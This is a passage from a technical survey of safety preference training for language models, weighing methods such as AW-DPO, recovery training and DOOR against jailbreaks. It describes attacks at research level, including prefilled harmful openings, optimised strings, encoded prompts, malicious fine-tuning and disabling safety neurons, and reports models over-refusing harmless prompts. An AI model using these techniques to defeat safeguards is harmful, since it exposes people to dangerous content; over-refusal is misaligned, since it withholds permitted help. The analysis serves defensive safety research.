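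Restricting which parameters were trained did not keep the change in behaviour to harmful requests. On Qwen, the circuit-trained model refused more than three times as many harmless prompts as the original model, which refused 5.2%. It wrongly refused fewer prompts than the model trained without the restriction, but it complied with 36% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, compared with 1% for the unrestricted model. The restriction did not protect mathematical ability either, since unrestricted DPO scored higher on GSM8K for all three models. One reason for these side effects may be that a neuron involved in refusal is also active on other text. Refusal also has no single location, since the circuits Yu and colleagues found in repeated searches of the same model overlapped by only 26% on average.

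Another approach restricts training to features that people can interpret. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, trained an adapter that can only strengthen or weaken such features inside the model. Preference training relied more on features for style and formatting than on those for concepts such as honesty. Even when developers know what training can adjust, the preference data may push the model towards something they did not intend.

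None of these methods links a particular part of a response to a particular part of the network. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a way to do so by masking gradients during training, so that chosen tokens or documents update only a chosen region. A developer could use this to send the signal from the reasoning to one set of parameters and the signal from the answer to another. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) used a version of the technique to concentrate knowledge of biology in designated parameters and then remove it. In a smaller synthetic test, little of the targeted knowledge leaked into the rest of the network. Neither paper's experiments involved preference pairs. Even with separate parameters, the answer would still depend on the reasoning before it, so a change to the reasoning could still change the answer.

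## What happens when the reasoning and the answer are weighted separately?

The reasoning trace and the final answer are the easiest components to separate. Hu and colleagues (ICLR 2026) trained on them separately to make models better at refusing disguised harmful requests. Their method, Alignment-Weighted DPO (AW-DPO), weights the DPO loss for each part by how much the chosen and rejected versions of that part differ in harmfulness.

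### When the reasoning and the answer disagree

Before any preference training, Hu and colleagues taught their models to reason about safety. An experiment with deactivated attention heads had persuaded them that refusals in existing models depend little on reasoning. They took 16,000 general and 4,000 safety-related instructions, each with an answer, and had GPT-4o write a reasoning trace leading to that answer. For a harmful request, the trace explained what was harmful and why the model should refuse. Models fine-tuned on this data resisted most attacks, but some still succeeded.

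The researchers inspected these failures and found that in about 15% of them, the reasoning and the answer didn't match. Either the reasoning was sound and the answer unsafe, or the reasoning was faulty and the answer safe, which still counts as a failure under their definition of a jailbreak. Hu and colleagues think ordinary DPO is enough for the other 85% but may overlook the mismatches, since it compares whole responses. They don't report how many mismatches remained after either DPO or AW-DPO, so their results don't test this directly.

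*Chain of Risk* (2026) names both mismatches between reasoning and answer. In an "Escape", the model gives a harmful answer after reasoning that looks harmless. For example, one prompt presented its request as content for a fictional game, and the model's reasoning seemed fairly benign, but its answer contained usable harmful recipes. In a "Leak", the model refuses in its answer, but only after working through dangerous practical details in its reasoning.

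In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) gave five reasoning models harmful prompts from two benchmarks and judged the reasoning and the answer separately. They also tried a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's reasoning. The table shows how often one part was safe and the other was not. "DS" marks versions of Llama and Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

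| Model | StrongReject | StrongReject, prefilled | SafeChain | SafeChain, prefilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-8B | 5.8% | 37.4% | 20.8% | 31.2% |
| DS-LLaMA3-8B | 23.6% | 28.8% | 22.4% | 26.2% |
| DS-Qwen3-8B | 2.6% | 33.2% | 15.0% | 34.4% |
| DS-Qwen2-14B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 20.2% | 22.0% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0% | 1.6% | 5.8% | 10.8% |

These are shares of all responses, whereas the 15% is a share of failures, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Zhou and colleagues also count a trace as safe if the model recognises the harm and turns towards refusal in a single sentence, even when other sentences contain dangerous detail, so they may miss some leaks. Even so, mismatches are common in several models, though GPT-oss-20B produced few.

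Some evidence from models that answer questions about images also suggests that whole-response DPO neglects the reasoning. In *Reasoning Matters*, Kong, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that the gap between chosen and rejected text grew faster in the answers than in the reasoning. They then trained a model on pairs of responses that differed only in the answer. It described non-existent objects about as often as a model trained on pairs that also differed in the reasoning, so the second model seems to have learned little from those differences. This fits the earlier worked example, in which learning on the reasoning stalled once the answers were far apart. Separate losses for the reasoning and the answer avoid that stall as long as the weight on the reasoning is above zero.

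### From prompts to preference pairs

AW-DPO builds its training data with the fine-tuned model and a judge model:

1. The fine-tuned model writes five responses to each prompt. The prompts are disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a synthetic safety dataset.
2. GPT-4o scores the harmfulness of the full response, the reasoning alone and the answer alone, each time with the prompt in view. A clear refusal scores 0, clearly unsafe content scores above 0.5, and full cooperation scores close to 1.
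3. Two responses to the same prompt form a pair if their full scores differ by more than 0.5. The less harmful response is the chosen one.
4. The scores for the reasoning and the answer determine the weights.
5. The model trains on the two weighted losses for three epochs, with $\beta = 0.2$.

The judging happens before training, so the extra cost over DPO lies almost entirely in preparing the data.

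Hu and colleagues describe step 3 differently in the appendix, where responses scoring below 0.5 become "rejected" and those above 0.5 "accepted". Those labels would teach the model to prefer harmful responses, but the trained models became safer, so this is presumably a slip. It is still unclear whether 0.5 is the required difference between two responses' scores or a cutoff for each score. Responses scoring 0.45 and 0.55 would form a pair only if 0.5 is a cutoff.

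The choice of prompts could also affect the result. WildJailbreak includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so that models trained on it don't learn to refuse too much. Hu and colleagues left these out, so none of their preference pairs contains a harmless request that the model should help with.

### Turning harm scores into weights

Let $h$ be GPT-4o's harm score for one part of a response. The method subtracts the rejected response's score from the chosen one's and divides each difference by the sum of the two:

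$$d_{\text{reas}} = h_{\text{reas}}(y_w) - h_{\text{reas}}(y_l), \qquad d_{\text{ans}} = h_{\text{ans}}(y_w) - h_{\text{ans}}(y_l)$$

$$w_{\text{reas}} = \frac{d_{\text{reas}}}{d_{\text{reas}} + d_{\text{ans}}}, \qquad w_{\text{ans}} = \frac{d_{\text{ans}}}{d_{\text{reas}} + d_{\text{ans}}}$$

The loss for a pair is then:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AW-DPO}} = -\,w_{\text{reas}} \log \sigma(m_{\text{reas}}) \;-\; w_{\text{ans}} \log \sigma(m_{\text{ans}})$$

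Each margin $m$ is the ordinary DPO margin, computed only from the tokens in that part.

Suppose the chosen response scores 0.1 for its reasoning and 0.1 for its answer, and the rejected response scores 0.2 and 0.9. The differences are −0.1 and −0.8, which add up to −0.9. Each weight is that part's share of the total, so the reasoning gets $0.1/0.9 = 0.11$ and the answer gets $0.8/0.9 = 0.89$. Most of the correction goes to the answer, where the scores differ more.

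Suppose the chosen response has harm scores of 0.4 for its reasoning and 0.1 for its answer, while the rejected response has 0.1 and 0.9. The chosen response is safer overall, but its reasoning is more harmful. The differences are +0.3 for the reasoning and −0.8 for the answer. Dividing each by their sum, −0.5, gives weights of −0.6 and 1.6.

| Chosen (reasoning, answer) | Rejected (reasoning, answer) | Weight on reasoning | Weight on answer |
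|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 0.1, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 0.4, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | −0.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.6, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.7 | −5 | 6 |
| 0.6, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.5 | 5 | −4 |

The formula works as intended in the top two rows, including the second, where the rejected response is a leak. In the other rows, one response has the better reasoning and the other has the better answer. The weights always add up to 1, but each can become very large when the differences nearly cancel. In the bottom row the weights also have the wrong signs, so training would favour the more harmful reasoning and the more harmful answer. Such a pair could enter the data only if GPT-4o still scored the chosen response as much safer overall. The formula doesn't prevent this, because GPT-4o scores the whole response and its parts separately, and its scores shift when the instructions are reworded.

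Sound reasoning with an unsafe answer is one of the two failures that AW-DPO was designed to correct, yet it easily produces negative weights. Suppose the rejected response has a reasoning score of 0.1 and the chosen response has a higher, and therefore worse, score. The weight on the reasoning is then negative whenever the chosen response's advantage in answer safety is larger than its disadvantage in reasoning. If the reasoning scores are equal, the weight is zero and the reasoning gets no signal.

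### What a negative weight does to the loss

Training with a positive weight widens the margin in favour of the chosen text, and training with a negative weight reverses it. With weights of −0.6 on the reasoning and 1.6 on the answer, the model learns to make the chosen reasoning less likely and the rejected reasoning more likely. This is sensible because the chosen reasoning was more harmful than the rejected reasoning.

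With a negative weight, the loss no longer has a minimum. The term $-w \log \sigma(m)$ falls without limit as the margin becomes more negative, and the gradient grows towards its maximum. With a positive weight, the term approaches zero as the margin grows, and the gradient fades. Swapping the labels on the reasoning would also push the margin down, but the push would fade once the model had learned the preference. The table compares negative weighting with label swapping for a weight of size 0.6. The last two columns show how strongly each loss pushes the margin down, leaving out the common factor $\beta$.

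| Margin on the reasoning | Loss with weight −0.6 | Push with weight −0.6 | Push with swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.42 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| −1 | −0.79 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| −3 | −1.83 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| −10 | −6.00 | 0.60 | 0.00003 |

The answer's term, by contrast, can lower the loss by at most $1.6 \times \log 2 \approx 1.1$ from its value at the start of training. If training went on long enough, suppressing the chosen reasoning would lower the loss more than improving the answer would. Such suppression can also affect other text, and the loss doesn't specify what the model should write instead.

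The paper doesn't mention clipping negative weights or report how often they occur. The implementation may still limit them, but Hu and colleagues promised to release their full code only once the paper was accepted. They multiply both weights by 0.2, which they found helped stabilise the loss. This changes −0.6 and 1.6 to −0.12 and 0.32, so the updates are smaller but the signs and ratio stay the same. Scaling factors from 0.05 to 0.5 gave similar attack success rates on one model, between 0.57% and 0.69%. Because training uses only three epochs and a small learning rate, the missing minimum may do little harm in practice.

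SafeDPO, which *BSO* (2026) describes, avoids the problem by swapping the preference labels before training whenever the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe. AW-DPO could do the same for each part, swapping the labels wherever the weight is negative and using its absolute value. Alternatively, it could set negative weights to zero, which would ignore that part of the pair.

### Results against models without reasoning traces

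Hu and colleagues tested safety on SORRY-Bench, using harmful requests in 44 categories. Each request appears in its original form and under 20 attacks: six writing styles, five persuasion techniques, four encodings such as Caesar cipher, and five other languages. They measured usefulness with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The main results compare three kinds of training:

| Model | Training | Average attack success rate | MMLU accuracy |
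|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Fine-tuning on reasoning traces | 7.57% | 44.14% |
| | DPO | 9.11% | 41.45% |
| | AW-DPO | 3.41% | 45.23% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Fine-tuning on reasoning traces | 7.60% | 51.57% |
| | DPO | 1.04% | 50.64% |
| | AW-DPO | 0.58% | 48.52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuning on reasoning traces | 5.42% | 58.93% |
| | DPO | 1.00% | 57.98% |
| | AW-DPO | 0.81% | 58.27% |
| Mistral-7B | Fine-tuning on reasoning traces | 6.57% | 55.39% |
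| | DPO | 3.78% | 41.45% |
| | AW-DPO | 0.91% | 54.70% |

AW-DPO had the lowest attack success rate on all four models, but the comparison with DPO doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. The DPO models had no reasoning traces and learned from a different set of preferences, BeaverTails, so the gap could come from the traces, the data, the separate losses or the weights. The traces also put AW-DPO at a disadvantage, because they give a judge more text in which to find harmful content.

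The figures suggest that the traces matter a great deal. On Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, over 90% of AW-DPO's advantage over DPO comes from the five other languages. On Llama-2, attacks in those languages succeeded 26.4% of the time against DPO and 4.1% against AW-DPO. But most of the improvement in those languages came before any preference training, since fine-tuning on traces had already lowered the rate to 7.8%, compared with 50.3% for safety fine-tuning without traces.

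The usefulness figures for Mistral also need checking. Hu and colleagues cite a drop from 48.32% to 41.45% as an example of how DPO can reduce usefulness. But Llama-2-7B has the same DPO figure and the same spread across subjects, 12.55%. Two models are unlikely to match on both numbers, so one row may contain a copying error. On the other models, AW-DPO's MMLU score is 3.8 points higher than DPO's for Llama-2, 0.3 points higher for Llama-3.1 and 2.1 points lower for Llama-3.2.

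### DPO and AW-DPO on the same data

Hu and colleagues came much closer to isolating the effect of the weighting by comparing standard DPO with AW-DPO on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, and the same dataset. The figures after ± appear to show the spread across the attacks in each group.

| Requests | DPO | AW-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original form | 1.82% | 1.82% |
| Writing styles | 1.21% ± 0.66 | 0.87% ± 0.56 |
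| Persuasion techniques | 0.68% ± 0.38 | 0.55% ± 0.47 |
| Encodings | 4.32% ± 6.5 | 0.11% ± 0.11 |
| Other languages | 1.73% ± 0.67 | 1.36% ± 0.61 |
| Average attack success rate | 1.83% | 0.81% |
| MMLU accuracy | 57.66% | 58.27% |

AW-DPO more than halved DPO's average attack success rate, but most of the difference comes from encoded prompts. The percentages are consistent with 440 prompts per attack, which would mean 169 successful attacks against DPO and 75 against AW-DPO. Encoded prompts account for 74 of the 94 additional successes against DPO. Without them, the rates are 1.24% for DPO and 0.98% for AW-DPO, a difference of 20 successes in about 7,500 attempts per model, which could easily be due to chance.

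The results on encoded prompts probably reflect a weakness to one encoding. With four encodings and an average of 4.32%, a spread of 6.5 is possible only if a single encoding caused most of the successes. The same model showed a similar pattern before preference training, when encoded prompts succeeded 6.02% ± 10.17 of the time. The original base model, which had no safety training, had a rate of only 0.28%, perhaps because it couldn't decode the prompts. The most likely explanation is that fine-tuning on reasoning traces made the model vulnerable to one encoding, and that DPO only partly corrected this while AW-DPO almost eliminated it. That would be a benefit, but a much narrower one than general resistance to disguised requests.

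Unweighted DPO produced most of the improvement from preference training. If both runs started from the model fine-tuned on traces, as the pipeline implies, DPO lowered the attack success rate from 5.42% to 1.83%, and AW-DPO lowered it by about another point. Hu and colleagues attribute the extra point to correcting mismatches. However, if mismatches made up 15% of this model's failures, they accounted for only 0.8 points of the original 5.42%, and DPO had probably already corrected some of them. So at least part of the extra point probably came from something else.

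The learning rate is one possible explanation for the gap between AW-DPO and DPO. On Llama-3.2-3B, doubling it from 0.0000005 to 0.000001 cut AW-DPO's attack success rate from 1.85% to 0.58%, a bigger change than the gap between the two methods on the 8B model. Hu and colleagues report that both methods are very sensitive to the learning rate, but they don't say whether they tuned it separately for DPO. They also report no repeated training runs.

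Even with identical settings, AW-DPO differs from DPO in more than its weights, since it also gives each part its own margin. Fixing both weights at 0.5 would show how much the separate losses contribute, and shuffling the weights among pairs would show whether it matters which pair gets which weights. Hu and colleagues report neither control. Dutulescu and colleagues did include a uniform-weight control in their GAW-PO experiments, and it recovered much of the benefit.

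### Where the method did worse

AW-DPO made Llama-3.2-3B less useful, lowering its MMLU accuracy from 51.57% after fine-tuning on traces to 48.52%. The DPO model scored 50.64%. A lower learning rate of 0.0000005 avoided most of this loss but made the model less safe. AW-DPO then scored 50.68% on MMLU, almost the same as DPO, but its attack success rate was 1.85%, compared with DPO's 1.04%. On this model, AW-DPO was safer than DPO only when it was also less useful, but the two were trained on different data, so this doesn't show that weighting is harmful.

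AW-DPO was also slightly worse than DPO without reasoning traces at resisting persuasive prompts on three of the four models. The largest difference was on Llama-2-7B, where such prompts succeeded 1.45% of the time against DPO and 2.82% against AW-DPO. This counts somewhat against the idea that better reasoning protects a model from clever arguments, though most of the differences are below half a percentage point.

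Hu and colleagues also compared AW-DPO with STAIR-DPO-3, which was trained using a more elaborate method that involves a search for good reasoning steps and three rounds of training. Both versions below started from the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B.

| Requests | AW-DPO | STAIR-DPO-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original form | 2.27% | 1.59% |
| Writing styles | 1.14% | 1.21% |
| Persuasion techniques | 0.95% | 1.45% |
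| Encodings | 0.57% | 0.34% |
| Other languages | 9.05% | 2.09% |
| Average attack success rate | 2.92% | 1.33% |
| MMLU accuracy | 65.29% | 71.34% |

STAIR-DPO-3 was safer on average and more useful, and the whole safety gap came from other languages. When Hu and colleagues applied AW-DPO to the base version of the same model instead, attack success fell to 0.81%, lower than STAIR-DPO-3's, but MMLU accuracy was 13 points lower. They point out that their method needs only one round of fine-tuning and one of preference training. For a developer who can run three rounds, these results favour STAIR-DPO-3.

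Three additional attacks gave mixed results on a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. AW-DPO reduced the success rate of persuasive adversarial prompts from 25% to 1.25%, and the average harm score under an adaptive attack from 5.17 to 1.75. GPTFuzz, which automatically mutates jailbreak templates, succeeded 5% of the time before and after AW-DPO. Hu and colleagues didn't run these attacks on a model trained with ordinary DPO, so we can't tell whether weighting the reasoning and answer separately contributed to the improvements.

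The source of the preference pairs also mattered. When Hu and colleagues trained three models on pairs generated by Llama-2-7B instead of by the models themselves, MMLU accuracy was one to two points higher, but attack success rates were two to three times as high, though still low. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose from 0.81% to 1.69%. Changing the source of the pairs affected that model's safety almost as much as switching between DPO and AW-DPO.

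The experiments can't detect whether AW-DPO makes models refuse too often. MMLU consists of exam questions, which a model has little reason to refuse, and the preference pairs contained no harmless requests that sound dangerous. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that training-based defences for reasoning models tend to make them refuse too much, without making them deliberate more about safety. It also reports that a simple classifier could predict from a model's internal state at the first token of reasoning whether it would refuse, with up to 88% balanced accuracy. If the outcome is largely settled that early, safer answers may not come from better reasoning. AW-DPO might have both problems, and testing it on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones would show whether it causes excessive refusal.

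### Later work on separate signals

No independent group appears to have repeated the same-data test as of December 2026. The closest comparison is *HiPO* (Kachroo, Caraeni and colleagues, 2026), which also adds up weighted DPO losses for different parts of a response, but in mathematics instead of safety. It uses GPT-4.1 to divide each response into a restatement of the question, the reasoning and the answer, and also keeps a loss on the whole response. Its weights are the same for every pair and never negative, so it avoids AW-DPO's problem with signs but can't adapt to which part of a response is at fault.

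The researchers trained each model in three stages that emphasised first the restatement, then the reasoning, then both. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 45.0% | 49.5% |
| DPO | 43.9% | 49.2% |
| HiPO, after the restatement stage | 46.8% | 49.4% |
| HiPO, after the reasoning stage | 44.1% | 53.2% |
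| HiPO, after the final stage | 43.7% | 53.7% |

HiPO did much better than DPO on Qwen, but on Llama its advantage had disappeared by the end. The comparison has the same flaw as AW-DPO's main table, because DPO trained on the original responses and HiPO on GPT-4.1's restructured versions. Each stage of HiPO also added more training. Training on one part alone gave clearer results. Training on the answer alone lowered average accuracy by 6.3 points on Qwen and about 2.1 on Llama. Qwen gained most from training on the restatement alone, and Llama from training on the reasoning alone. The best weighting therefore seems to depend on the model.

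Kong and colleagues address a link that AW-DPO leaves out. In AW-DPO, each answer's probability depends on its own reasoning, so the loss compares a safe answer after one trace with an unsafe answer after another. If the rejected response had the better reasoning, the model never sees a safe answer following it. Their method, RC-DPO, keeps ordinary DPO and adds a loss that holds the preferred answer $a_w$ fixed while changing the reasoning from good ($c_w$) to corrupted ($c_l$):

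$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RC}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \left[ \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_w \mid x, c_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w \mid x, c_w)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_w \mid x, c_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w \mid x, c_l)} \right] \right)$$

RC-DPO teaches the model that good reasoning should make the good answer more likely. On a test of image descriptions, it lowered the rate of hallucinated objects on all four models. On MM-Eureka, the rate fell from 34.0% to 21.3%, compared with 29.0% for whole-response DPO. RC-DPO also used its own training data, with good reasoning found by a search procedure, so the new loss may not account for all of the improvement.

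Separate judgements of the reasoning and the answer can also be combined into a single training signal. SARA, a reinforcement learning method developed by Zhou and colleagues, scores both parts but combines the scores into one reward and gives every token in the response the same credit, as in GRPO. They report that SARA substantially reduced mismatches, with and without prefilling, while the models remained useful. If so, a response-level signal can correct disagreements between reasoning and answer, provided that the reward takes both into account. Comparing SARA with AW-DPO on the same model would show whether assigning credit separately to the reasoning and the answer adds anything.

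A later security study points to a weakness that AW-DPO's tests could not reveal. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) consider attackers who can edit a model's parameters, as anyone can with an openly released model. These attackers can disable safety training by switching off a few thousand neurons. *Addition by Subtraction* cites AW-DPO as an example of safety training through reasoning, and reports that models trained this way still depend on a small set of neurons, much as the original models do.

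## Which kind of training resists jailbreaks better?

A jailbreak only has to get the model past its refusal. How hard that is depends partly on which parts of the model's response were changed by safety training, so jailbreaks are a natural test of component-level training. Several methods now weight particular tokens or score the reasoning separately, and most have lower reported attack success rates than ordinary preference training. But most also add reasoning traces, new data or extra training stages. Where experiments separate the effects, these additions usually account for most of the improvement.

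### Why the first few tokens matter

Refusals tend to open with the same few words. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its responses to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) supplied the opening words of a refusal and let base models, which had no safety training, continue the response. Without a supplied opening, the Llama-2 base model responded harmfully to 68.6% of the requests and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. With the opening "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Text that begins as a refusal usually continues as one, so safety training can appear to succeed by making that opening likely and changing little else.

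To find out whether training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their base versions one position at a time. They gave both models a harmful request and the first $k-1$ tokens of a harmful answer, which a jailbroken GPT-3.5 had written. They then measured how much the two predictions for the next token differed:

$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

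The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. This quantity, the KL divergence, is zero when the predictions are identical. If only two tokens are possible, training that raises the probability of one from 10% to 95% gives a divergence of about 2.0, while training that raises it from 50% to 55% gives only 0.005.

In both the Llama and Gemma models, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Other researchers had seen a similar pattern in tasks unrelated to safety, so part of it may be a general effect of fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues also give a reason specific to safety. People who write example responses rarely begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own responses, and once nearly all of them open with a refusal, there are few chances to penalise it for continuing a harmful opening.

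An attacker can write the opening of the model's response. When Qi and colleagues prefilled Llama-2-7B-Chat's response with five tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued harmfully 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% with 40 tokens. Other attacks get the model to produce a similar opening itself, by optimising text appended to the request or by sampling many responses with different settings.

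*ERPO* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) later found the same weakness in a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the attack success rate was 0.8% for plain requests and 61.9% with a prefilled opening. In models that reason before answering, the vulnerable opening is the start of the reasoning instead of the start of the answer. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) trained such a model and aimed optimised strings at the start of its reasoning. About 31% of the model's responses then never reached the marker that ends the reasoning, although most of those were still harmless.

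### Teaching a model to recover

Qi and colleagues tried two remedies, each for a different kind of attack. To protect a finished model, they trained it to refuse even after a harmful answer had begun. They used 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model learned to refuse straight after the request, and otherwise it was first given between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer and learned to refuse from there. They mixed in ordinary requests with the model's original answers to preserve its usefulness.

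The table shows attack success rates on Llama-2-7B-Chat before and after this training. The name in brackets is the set of requests.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilled opening of 5 tokens (HEx-PHI) | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilled opening of 40 tokens (HEx-PHI) | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised string (HEx-PHI) | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised string (AdvBench) | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Repeated sampling (HEx-PHI) | 54.9% | 11.3% |
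| Repeated sampling (MaliciousInstruct) | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. Its measured divergence from the base model also rose at later token positions, so the training changed more than the opening of the response. The training used no component weights, since every token of the refusal counted equally in the loss and only the text before the refusal was different.

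The smallest improvement was against optimised strings, and later results suggest that this kind of recovery training protects against fewer kinds of attack than it first appeared to. Feng and colleagues tested Backtrack, which teaches a model to emit a reset marker and start again when a response has gone wrong. They compared it with fine-tuning and DPO on ordinary safety data, starting from the Llama-3-8B base model. On AdvBench, Backtrack cut the success rate of prefilled openings from 90.8% to 0.2%. But a model that learns to recover from a bad opening can still fail to recognise a disguised request. Attacks that optimised the whole prompt succeeded 82% of the time against Backtrack, compared with 80% against the DPO model, and optimised strings succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 72%.

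*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the token-level measurement on reasoning models. After training with its method, the models' divergence from the base model stayed high throughout responses to harmful requests but low on general tasks. Safety training therefore doesn't have to be shallow. However, the measurement only shows how much the predictions changed, and a large change at every position doesn't guarantee better judgement about the request.

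### Limits and weights on particular tokens

The second remedy is for attackers who can fine-tune a model, and here Qi and colleagues did treat tokens differently. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps, and the largest changes were again in the first few tokens. The researchers designed a fine-tuning loss that a company could impose on customers who train its models on their own data:

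$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\!\left( \beta_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \right)$$

This loss resembles the DPO loss, but it has no rejected response, and each position has its own $\beta_t$. Its gradient is the ordinary fine-tuning gradient with each token's term multiplied by $2\sigma(-\beta_t \ell_t)$, where $\ell_t$ is the token's log-ratio. This factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was in the original model. Once a token is ten times as likely, the factor is 0.02 if $\beta_t = 2$ and 0.89 if $\beta_t = 0.1$. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, which allowed very little change in the opening but almost free change after it.

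They also tested using the same $\beta$ at every position, a comparison that many studies of token weighting lack. The table shows harmful response rates after malicious fine-tuning on either harmful examples or examples that teach unconditional obedience. The last column shows accuracy after harmless fine-tuning on the mathematics dataset GSM8K.

| Limit on change | Harmful examples | Obedience examples | GSM8K accuracy |
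|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard fine-tuning) | 88.9% | 79.5% | 41.7% |
| $\beta = 0.1$ everywhere | 86.2% | 41.6% | 39.4% |
| $\beta = 0.5$ everywhere | 7.2% | 17.1% | 34.8% |
| $\beta = 2$ everywhere | 0.5% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| Strong on the first five tokens only | 4.6% | 8.1% | 37.4% |

Concentrating the limit on early tokens worked better than a uniform $\beta$ of 0.5 in all three columns. This is good evidence that position matters, though the uniform limit already provided most of the protection, as uniform weights did in the GAW-PO experiment. The method also depended on raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. Without that, the harmful response rates were 29.1% and 69.6%, because the limit has no effect until the model has begun to change. The gradual increase alone didn't help against harmful examples, where the rate was 89.4%.

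In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) weight the tokens of the refusal itself. They first criticise DPO because its gradient fades once training has pushed the likelihoods of the two responses far apart, as in the earlier worked example. This happens even if the refusal has become no more likely, or has become less likely through likelihood displacement.

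Their method, DOOR, therefore trains refusal and suppression with separate terms. The version with token weights, W-DOOR, has a loss of the form:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t a_t \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid \tilde x, y_{w,<t}) \;+\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}}(y_l)$$

- $y_w$ is the refusal and $y_l$ the harmful response.
- $\tilde x$ is the request followed by the opening of a harmful response, as in the recovery examples of Qi and colleagues.
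- $a_t$ is the weight on token $t$ of the refusal. In DOOR, every weight is 1.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}}$ penalises the harmful response, with a push that fades as that response becomes rarer.

The weights are calculated from two other models, as in TIS-DPO. A refusal token gets a high weight if a preference-trained model, such as one trained with DPO, gives it a much higher probability than the reference model does. Zhao and colleagues intend the high weights to fall on words that change a response's direction, such as "However", and on the start of a safety disclaimer.

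DOOR reportedly made models substantially more resistant to prefilled openings, optimised strings and attacks spread over several turns, and W-DOOR's token weights reportedly improved resistance further. Since the two methods share the same two terms, comparing them nearly isolates the effect of the weights. However, weights that average more than 1 also strengthen the refusal term relative to the unlearning term. Comparing W-DOOR with a version that gives every refusal token the average weight would show whether it matters which tokens get more weight.

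### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

Other methods train a model to reason about whether a request is safe before answering it. Some score the reasoning separately, but even then the reasoning tokens may not receive a separate training signal.

| Method | What the judge or preference assesses | Where the signal goes |
|---|---|---|
| RAPO | Safety reasoning and final response, separately | Every token equally |
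| SAVeR² | Four qualities of the reasoning and answer | Every token equally |
| ERPO | Complete responses, including reasoning | Every token, through ordinary DPO |
| TARS | The final answer only | Every token, including the reasoning |

RAPO and SAVeR², like SARA, judge components of a response but add the scores into one reward for the whole response, so their training is response-level. STAIR trains at the component level too, using preferences between individual reasoning steps, but its lead over AW-DPO could also come from its search and extra rounds of training.

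Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RAPO* that more complex attacks call for more safety reasoning. They sorted jailbreak prompts into three levels of complexity and gave them to a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. At the hardest level, safety-related text made up 24.8% of the reasoning when the model refused and 6.4% when the attack succeeded. The safety reasoning may not have caused the refusals, since the model could have discussed safety more because it was already going to refuse.

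RAPO first fine-tunes a model to begin its reasoning with a separate paragraph about safety. During reinforcement learning, a judge rates the prompt's complexity and scores that paragraph. The score is 1 if the level of detail suits the prompt, 0 if the paragraph is too superficial or too long, and −1 if it isn't about safety. The final response gets a separate score of 1 for refusing a harmful request or helping with a harmless one, and −1 otherwise. The original model, given special instructions, acts as the judge.

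Wei and colleagues tested each stage on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, using disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak. They used a classifier to measure success based on both the reasoning and the answer.

| Training | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Original model | 70.9% |
| Fine-tuning on safety reasoning | 36.1% |
| Then rewarding only the safety reasoning | 34.4% |
| Then rewarding only the final response | 22.3% |
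| Then rewarding both (RAPO) | 15.8% |

Fine-tuning on safety reasoning produced nearly two thirds of the total reduction. Rewarding the final response removed another 13.8 points, and also scoring the reasoning removed 6.5 more. The reasoning score did little by itself, so it seems mainly useful as a supplement to a score for the response. It was also noisy. Even in the last round of training, the judge rated only 22% of this model's safety paragraphs as adequate.

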